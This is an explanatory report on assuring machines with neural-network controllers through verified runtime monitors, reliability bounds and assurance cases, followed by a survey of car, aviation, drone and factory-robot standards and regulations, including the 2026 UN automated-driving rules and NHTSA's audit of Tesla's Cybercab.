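Even a sensible monitoring rule may be a poor indicator of danger in unusual conditions. On 12 May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, were trying to recover from a series of stalls. A monitor treated any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft was actually rolling that fast, but the monitor triggered a reset that blanked the cockpit displays for a while.

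The monitor did what its designers had specified. Littlewood and Rushby treat the match between a rule and the physical event as a question of reliability, because the match can be good in one situation and bad in the next. The probability of imperfection doesn't cover that, so an assessor needs separate evidence, mostly from tests, that the rule identifies the dangerous situations and few others.

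### Needless interventions

The main controller can't prevent needless interventions, because the monitor can act on its own. Littlewood and Rushby's bound on these interventions has the same form, a term for shared parts plus a product. The product is the rate at which an imperfect monitor would intervene needlessly times the probability that it is imperfect in this respect.

Suppose tests show that even an imperfect monitor would brake needlessly at most once in 1,000 hours, and the probability that the monitor is imperfect is again one in 1,000. Leaving out shared parts, the monitor then brakes needlessly at most 10⁻⁶ times per hour, ten times the rate of undetected failures. If a needless emergency stop does a tenth as much harm on average as an undetected failure, the two contribute equally to the total risk.

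This calculation leaves out interventions caused by a cautious rule, such as one that treats an uncertain gap as too short. The monitor is working correctly, but the car still stops needlessly. Testers have to measure these interventions separately, per hour of driving.

### The argument for one driving function

Safety engineers usually set out this evidence in an assurance case, a document that states claims about a system and uses evidence to argue for them. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, want every step of the argument to be deductive, so that the conclusion must be true if the claims supporting it are. This requirement often reveals missing evidence. For example, "we have verified the monitor, so the car keeps its distance" isn't deductive, because the sensors could be wrong or the brakes could fail.

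The table applies this to a car that must keep a safe distance from the one in front. A neural network plans the driving, and a monitor triggers braking when the gap falls below the RSS distance.

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The RSS rule prevents collisions with the car in front | Computer-checked proof | Both cars brake within the stated limits | Ice, or a car ahead that swerves and reveals a slower one |
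| The monitor carries out the rule | Proof that compares the code with the specification | The compiler and processor work correctly | Rounding errors and hardware faults |
| The car brakes as the model predicts | Brake tests and a ModelPlex monitor | Any deviation stays within a known limit | A sudden loss of grip when it is too late to stop |
| The measured gap is accurate enough | Tests of camera and radar against a reference | The two rarely make dangerous errors together | Weather or objects missing from the tests |
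| The planner rarely needs the monitor | 30,000 hours without a dangerous command | The test roads resemble those in operation | Every retrained version needs new tests |
| Braking is a safe response | Track tests and simulated traffic | Drivers behind can stop in time | Rear-end collisions after needless braking |

Suppose the camera and radar both dangerously overestimate the gap at the same time once in a million hours. With the earlier planner and monitor figures, the bound is 10⁻⁶ + 10⁻⁷, or 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ undetected failures per hour. Making the monitor ten times less likely to be imperfect would reduce the total by only about 8%. Testing would also have to support the sensor figure, which takes three million hours without a joint error. The proof and the monitor greatly reduce the testing needed for the planner, but not for perception.

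### The dispute over proofs about the physical world

Some AI researchers hope to extend proofs to far more capable systems acting in the physical world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes guarantees with three components. A world model describes how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in that model.

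The best argument for this programme is that a proof covers every situation in the model, including those no tester thought of, and the model doesn't have to be exact. RSS, for example, needs only a limit on how hard the driver in front brakes, not a prediction of what that driver will do. A small program can also check a finished proof, so people don't have to trust the AI system that found it. This advantage grows as AI systems get better at proving theorems.

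Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that such proofs can at best apply to rough approximations of the physical world. The critics' best argument is that the limits in the model have to be wide enough to include whatever actually happens, but narrow enough to let the machine do something useful. Allowing for ice already makes RSS following distances impractically long. Usable limits are much harder to find for what people might do, or for how a street scene might look to a camera. Better theorem provers can't solve this problem, because the limits have to be chosen before the proof begins.

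ModelPlex partly addresses the critics' objection, since a machine can check the limits during operation and switch to a backup action when conditions exceed them. For example, the water tank can close its valve and a car can brake. But this works only if the measurements show the deviation while a safe action is still available. For some harms that worry AI researchers, such as the release of a dangerous virus, there may be no measurable deviation until the harm occurs.

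The case for proofs is therefore strong where engineers can measure the relevant quantities and physics limits how fast they can change, as with braking distances or a drone's turning radius. The critics are right about perception, at least for now. Engineers can prove that a car will stop for every pedestrian its perception system reports in time, given enough grip, but they still need tests to estimate how often the system fails to report one.

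## Meeting the standards and laws for cars, drones and factory machines

Who has the authority to accept a safety argument depends on the machine and the country. Laws bind everyone who sells the machine, while standards are voluntary unless a law, an authority or a customer demands them. As of December 2026, none of the main rules for cars, drones and factory robots requires a mathematical proof. Most call for tests and a documented argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and under several, a monitor can support part of that argument.

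### Four standards for cars

ISO 26262, last revised in 2018, deals with faults in a car's electronics and software. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could injure people, how often the situation arises and whether the driver could prevent the harm. These ratings determine a safety level from A to D, with D the strictest. A driverless car has no driver to prevent the harm, so many of its hazards fall into the stricter levels. The standard recommends formal verification of software at levels C and D but doesn't require it.

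ISO 26262 also lets engineers divide a requirement between two components if they are sufficiently independent. For example, a monitor can take on a whole level D requirement, while the component it watches needs only ordinary quality management. This comes close to a rule on runtime assurance. However, the monitor must be able to meet the requirement alone, and the engineers must show that no shared fault could defeat both components, so a monitor that gets its distance measurements from the main controller's camera network would not qualify.

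A camera network that misses a pedestrian usually hasn't broken down, so ISO 26262 mostly doesn't cover such errors. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when every part works as designed but the design isn't good enough. Engineers look for conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour, then improve the design or restrict the operating domain. They must also argue that few dangerous situations remain undiscovered. The standard doesn't set a required number of test miles, so the assessor has to judge whether the search was thorough.

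ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends both standards to learned components. Developers who follow it set safety requirements for the component and its training data, argue that the trained component meets them, and keep checking that it does once it is in service. A PAS is a provisional document that ISO can publish faster than a full standard.

UL 4600, first published in 2020, covers the safety case for the whole vehicle. Its lead author was Philip Koopman, one of the critics of RSS. The standard contains long lists of topics that the safety case must address and requires an independent assessment, but it doesn't specify how safe the car has to be. Developers also have to define measurements that would reveal a false claim in the safety case. For example, if the argument depends on the monitor rarely having to correct the planner, they should count the monitor's interventions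 in service.

### The United Nations rules on automated driving

The UN's vehicle-standards forum approved the first global rules for driverless vehicles in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The forum voted twice because the rules belong to two international agreements with different members. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self driving cars* reports that more than half of the 62 parties to the 1958 agreement voted, all in favour. Under this agreement, one country's authority approves a type of vehicle before sale, and the other countries that apply the regulation accept the approval.

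The 1958 version is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) sent the draft, provisionally numbered 185, to the 62 parties on 30 July. Unless more than a fifth of them (at least 13) object within six months, it becomes a regulation and enters into force at the end of January 2027, except in countries that have objected or said they won't apply it yet. The European Union adds such regulations to its own approval system, either as requirements or as alternatives to EU legislation (European Commission, 2025).

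The United States, Canada and China are not parties to the 1958 agreement. They belong to the 1998 agreement, which doesn't change national law by itself but requires a government that votes for a regulation to put it through its own rule-making process. China is already writing mandatory national standards based on the text, with more detailed technical requirements, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). In January, NHTSA (2026) asked the public how the draft should relate to any future American rules.

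According to Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026), both versions require the manufacturer to run audited safety processes throughout the vehicle's life and to provide structured evidence that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk. The manufacturer must test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads. The January draft's benchmark is a competent and careful driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). This benchmark is stricter than the average driver used in Waymo's crash comparison.

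The rules contain few fixed tests with a pass mark. In the session reports collected in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a co-chair of the drafting group said that the rules depend more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service. This approach suits learned components, because developers could train a network to pass any fixed list of manoeuvres, but it leaves much to the authority's judgement. An authority that doesn't notice that the monitor and the planner share a camera network may approve a car that a stricter authority would reject, and other countries then have to accept the approval. The draft guidance to the rules should reduce such differences, because it covers the structure of the safety case, the credibility of simulations and the authority's own confirmatory tests.

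### Self-certification and Tesla's Cybercab

No US authority approves a car's design before sale. NHTSA writes the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, manufacturers certify that their cars meet them, and the agency checks afterwards. The standards cover equipment such as brakes, lights and mirrors, but not how well software drives.

Tesla began carrying passengers in its Cybercab in Austin on 3 September 2026. The car has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, and Tesla had certified that it complied with every applicable standard. NHTSA opened an audit the same day. *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the agency's notice, lists about 1,000 vehicles and says the agency will consider how far the certification depended on treating some standards as inapplicable.

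A week later the agency turned its questions into a legal order. *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the order contains 21 requests, which Tesla must answer under oath, with penalties of up to $139 million. One request asks which standards Tesla thinks don't apply to a car without a driver. Lambert expects the answer to be the core of Tesla's defence, since most of the standards were written for cars that people drive.

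The argument is reasonable as a criticism of the standards, because a brake pedal is no use in a car that nobody drives. It is weaker as a reading of the law, because the braking standard explicitly requires a foot control to activate the service brakes. NHTSA is revising the rules on brake pedals, wipers, lighting and mirrors in eight rulemakings, but says that the existing standards remain in force until it has finished. It had already studied how 81 of the standards apply to unconventional vehicles and asked for comments on the results in *Technical Translation Research; Request for Comment* (2025).

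Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, instead petitioned the agency and received approval in July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*).

Tesla asked for eight more weeks to reply and got until 30 October. It met the deadline, but the public version of its answer is one sentence declaring the whole file confidential, according to Rivers (2026), in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*. Rivers also mentions a question about whether Tesla fitted temporary controls to certify the car, which could be a problem because a manufacturer may not disable required safety equipment.

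An assessor shouldn't judge Tesla's driving software by the outcome of the audit. The Cybercab could fail for lack of a pedal however safely its network drives, or pass with a network that often makes dangerous mistakes. A proved monitor and a verified backup controller wouldn't make up for the missing pedal. Federal law deals with dangerous driving software mainly through recalls, after the cars are on the road. States can demand more. California, for example, required permits and suspended Cruise's.

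### Runtime assurance as a route to certifying aircraft

An authority certifies a system after finding that it meets the criteria for its class. Hobbs and colleagues see runtime assurance as a near-term path to certification for controllers that nobody can verify by conventional means. The developer verifies the monitor and the backup, and does not have to make the main controller meet standards that may not apply to its design.

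ASTM F3269, revised in 2021, is an aircraft standard based on this idea. It describes a Simplex-style design with a complex function, a monitor, one or more recovery functions and a switch. The developer identifies the hazards that the complex function could cause and shows that the monitor and recovery functions deal with them. The monitor must act early enough for the recovery to work. The design also includes a component that checks that the monitor's input data is trustworthy before the monitor uses it. The developer must assure all these protective parts as rigorously as the hazard demands, but does not have to assure the complex function to that level.

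This design works well for a learned autopilot if its monitor reads a GPS position. It is a poor fit for a learned camera system that is the aircraft's only way of detecting obstacles, because the monitor has no trustworthy input against which to check the system's output.

Aviation authorities don't have to accept a standard just because ASTM has published it. Unless the authority has already accepted F3269 for that class of aircraft, the manufacturer has to agree its use with the authority in advance, along with the other methods for showing compliance. An assessor should ask for the authority's written acceptance and check which edition and aircraft it covers. Auto GCAS is good evidence that the design works, but it is a military system that protects trained pilots, so a civil authority doesn't have to treat it as a precedent.

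Hobbs and colleagues add that runtime assurance should increase confidence in safety but doesn't remove the need for some confidence in the main controller. Littlewood and Rushby's bound illustrates this. If the monitor has a one in 1,000 chance of being imperfect and shares nothing with the main controller, the main controller can issue a dangerous command at most once in a million hours for the system to meet the airliner target of 10⁻⁹ per hour. Supporting that figure takes three million hours of testing without a failure. In practice, aviation authorities ask for a process such as DO-178C rather than these probabilities, but the calculation suggests that a monitor can't make an airliner safe enough if nothing is known about the network it monitors.

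The requirements for smaller drones are easier to meet. In the European Union, operators of drones that are too risky for the basic rules but don't need full certification usually follow a method called the Specific Operations Risk Assessment. It requires containment, meaning that the drone mustn't fly into neighbouring areas. Where those areas are sensitive, the operator must show that no single failure can take the drone beyond its buffer zone. Developers must also write any software whose errors could take it that far to a standard that the authority recognises. An independent geofence unit that can end the flight is a natural way to meet both requirements, and the autopilot may then contain an unverified neural network. NASA's Safeguard has this structure.

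### Guidance on learned components in aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has written the most detailed guidance on certifying the network itself. The second issue of its concept paper, from March 2024, covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them. It doesn't yet cover systems that act without human oversight, or networks that keep learning in service.

Tracing requirements to code doesn't work for a neural network, so the paper replaces it with a process called learning assurance. The developer defines the operating domain, shows that the training and test data represent it, and documents the training. The developer then verifies the network twice, first after training and again in the form that will run on the aircraft's computer, because rounding differences between the two can undermine a proof. Formal methods are one accepted way to gather this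 evidence. EASA and Collins Aerospace tried them on a network, similar to those in VNN-COMP, that estimates the remaining life of a mechanical part.

EASA treats a monitor with a conventional backup as protection against the risk that remains after learning assurance, not as a substitute for learning assurance. This approach is more demanding than F3269 and more realistic about perception.

The concept paper is guidance, so complying with it doesn't guarantee a certificate. EASA began turning it into formal rules with a proposal in November 2025. A joint committee of the aviation standards organisations SAE International and EUROCAE has also been developing a process standard for learned components, numbered ARP6983 and ED-324. Its first issue covers only networks whose training ends before they enter service. As with F3269, an applicant can rely on having developed a network to ARP6983 only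 once the authority recognises the standard.

### Factory robots and the EU Machinery Regulation

The 2025 revision of ISO 10218 is the main standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers the complete installation, including the gripper, the workpiece and the people nearby. Part 2 now includes the guidance from ISO/TS 15066 on sharing a workspace, including the separation distance. The revision also drops the term "collaborative robot" and uses "collaborative" only for applications, because an arm that is safe with a soft gripper can be dangerous when it holds a knife.

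Each safety function, such as a protective stop or a speed limit, must meet a stated level of reliability regardless of which program controls the arm. The standard therefore allows the arm to be controlled by a network like the one that packs accessory bags for Siemens.

Engineers normally calculate a safety function's failure rate from that of its hardware. This is not enough when the safety function itself uses a neural network, for example to detect people in camera images, because the network can miss a person even when all the hardware is working. To support performance level d by testing, engineers would need three million hours without a dangerous miss.

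The European Union's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. For most machines, manufacturers may assess conformity themselves. But if a safety function relies on machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", it must be assessed by a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a government. This applies to both separate safety components and safety systems built into a machine.

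The law doesn't make clear whether "self-evolving" includes a network that stops learning before sale. A manufacturer could argue that a fixed network doesn't evolve. An opponent could reply that its behaviour evolved during training, and that this is why an outsider should examine it. The second reading fits the purpose of the rule better, since a fixed network can miss a person just as easily as one that keeps learning. A manufacturer should settle the question with a notified body before designing the product, because a late assessment could delay sales.

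The regulation also requires the control system of a machine with such behaviour, or with some degree of autonomy, to keep the machine within its defined task and movement space. A conventional monitor on the arm's position can enforce this legal constraint.

### The same two questions in each sector

| Regime | May an unverified network command the machine if a verified monitor bounds it? | Who must show that the monitor works? |
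|---|---|---|
| Cars, United States | Yes, no federal standard covers either of them | Nobody before sale, but the manufacturer must answer if NHTSA investigates |
| Cars, UN regulation (expected in force January 2027) | Possibly, if the safety case supports it | The manufacturer, to the approval authority |
| Certified aircraft, EASA guidance | Not on the strength of the monitor alone | The applicant, to EASA |
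| Drones of moderate risk, European Union | Yes, where containment is the main concern | The operator, to the national authority, usually with the manufacturer's evidence |
| Factory robots, European Union | Yes | The manufacturer of the robot or the installation, and a notified body if the monitor itself uses self-evolving machine learning |

Much of this pattern follows from how easily each machine can stop. A robot arm can usually stop within a second and stay stopped, so a simple monitor protects people well. An airliner has to keep flying, so its backup must be able to land it. Cars are in between. For them, the large difference between the American and UN rows comes from law, not engineering. The same robotaxi could be sold in Texas with no outside review of its monitor but need a full safety case in Germany.

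### Duties after release

In the United States, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving since 2021. In 2026 the agency sought approval to continue the requirement for three more years, in a streamlined form that focuses on safety-critical information (NHTSA, 2026). The quality of the reports depends on the companies' data. NHTSA (2025) opened an audit after Tesla reported numerous crashes several months or more late, although the order in force at the time required most of these reports within one or five days. Tesla attributed the delays to a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

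In the United States, manufacturers don't need renewed approval for a software update. The Waymo release that made cars pass stopped school buses went to the whole fleet without outside review, and the recall came almost four months later. Under the 1958 agreement, the manufacturer must tell the approval authority about changes to an approved vehicle, and the authority decides whether it needs new evidence. Regulation No. 156 separately already requires an audited process for working out which updates affect an approved system, and retraining a driving network would probably affect one.

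The new UN rules add continuous monitoring. Manufacturers must report serious occurrences and fit a data recorder, and the draft guidance defines which events count as critical. In October 2026 the European Commission proposed further amendments, including an emergency recovery plan for fleet-wide failures (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The plan is a sensible addition after the San Francisco power cut.

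Aviation has the strictest control over updates. The authority must approve any major change to a certified design before the aircraft flies with it, and retraining a network that affects safety would normally be a major change. Runtime assurance could save the most work here, because the proof of the monitor still holds after retraining. If the authority agrees that the monitor bounds every hazard from the network, it could treat retraining as a smaller change. Manufacturers also have to report failures that could endanger an aircraft. The reporting rules for small drones are lighter. In the United States, the pilot of a small commercial drone has ten days to report an accident that causes a serious injury, a loss of consciousness or more than $500 of damage to someone else's property.

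Factory machines require less reporting but more record-keeping. The Machinery Regulation requires a log of the safety software versions installed after sale, which must be available for five years after each installation. Machines with self-evolving or autonomous behaviour must also record data on the decisions of their software-based safety systems, and this data must be kept for a year. Authorities can request these records to check whether a machine complied.

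A factory owner who changes a machine takes on the manufacturer's duties if the change, physical or digital, wasn't part of the manufacturer's plans and creates a new hazard or raises an existing risk enough to need new protective measures. Retraining the packing network to handle another bag wouldn't usually count if the existing safety functions still protected the workers. If the new task put a blade in the gripper, those functions might no longer be enough, and the owner would have to assess the whole application again.
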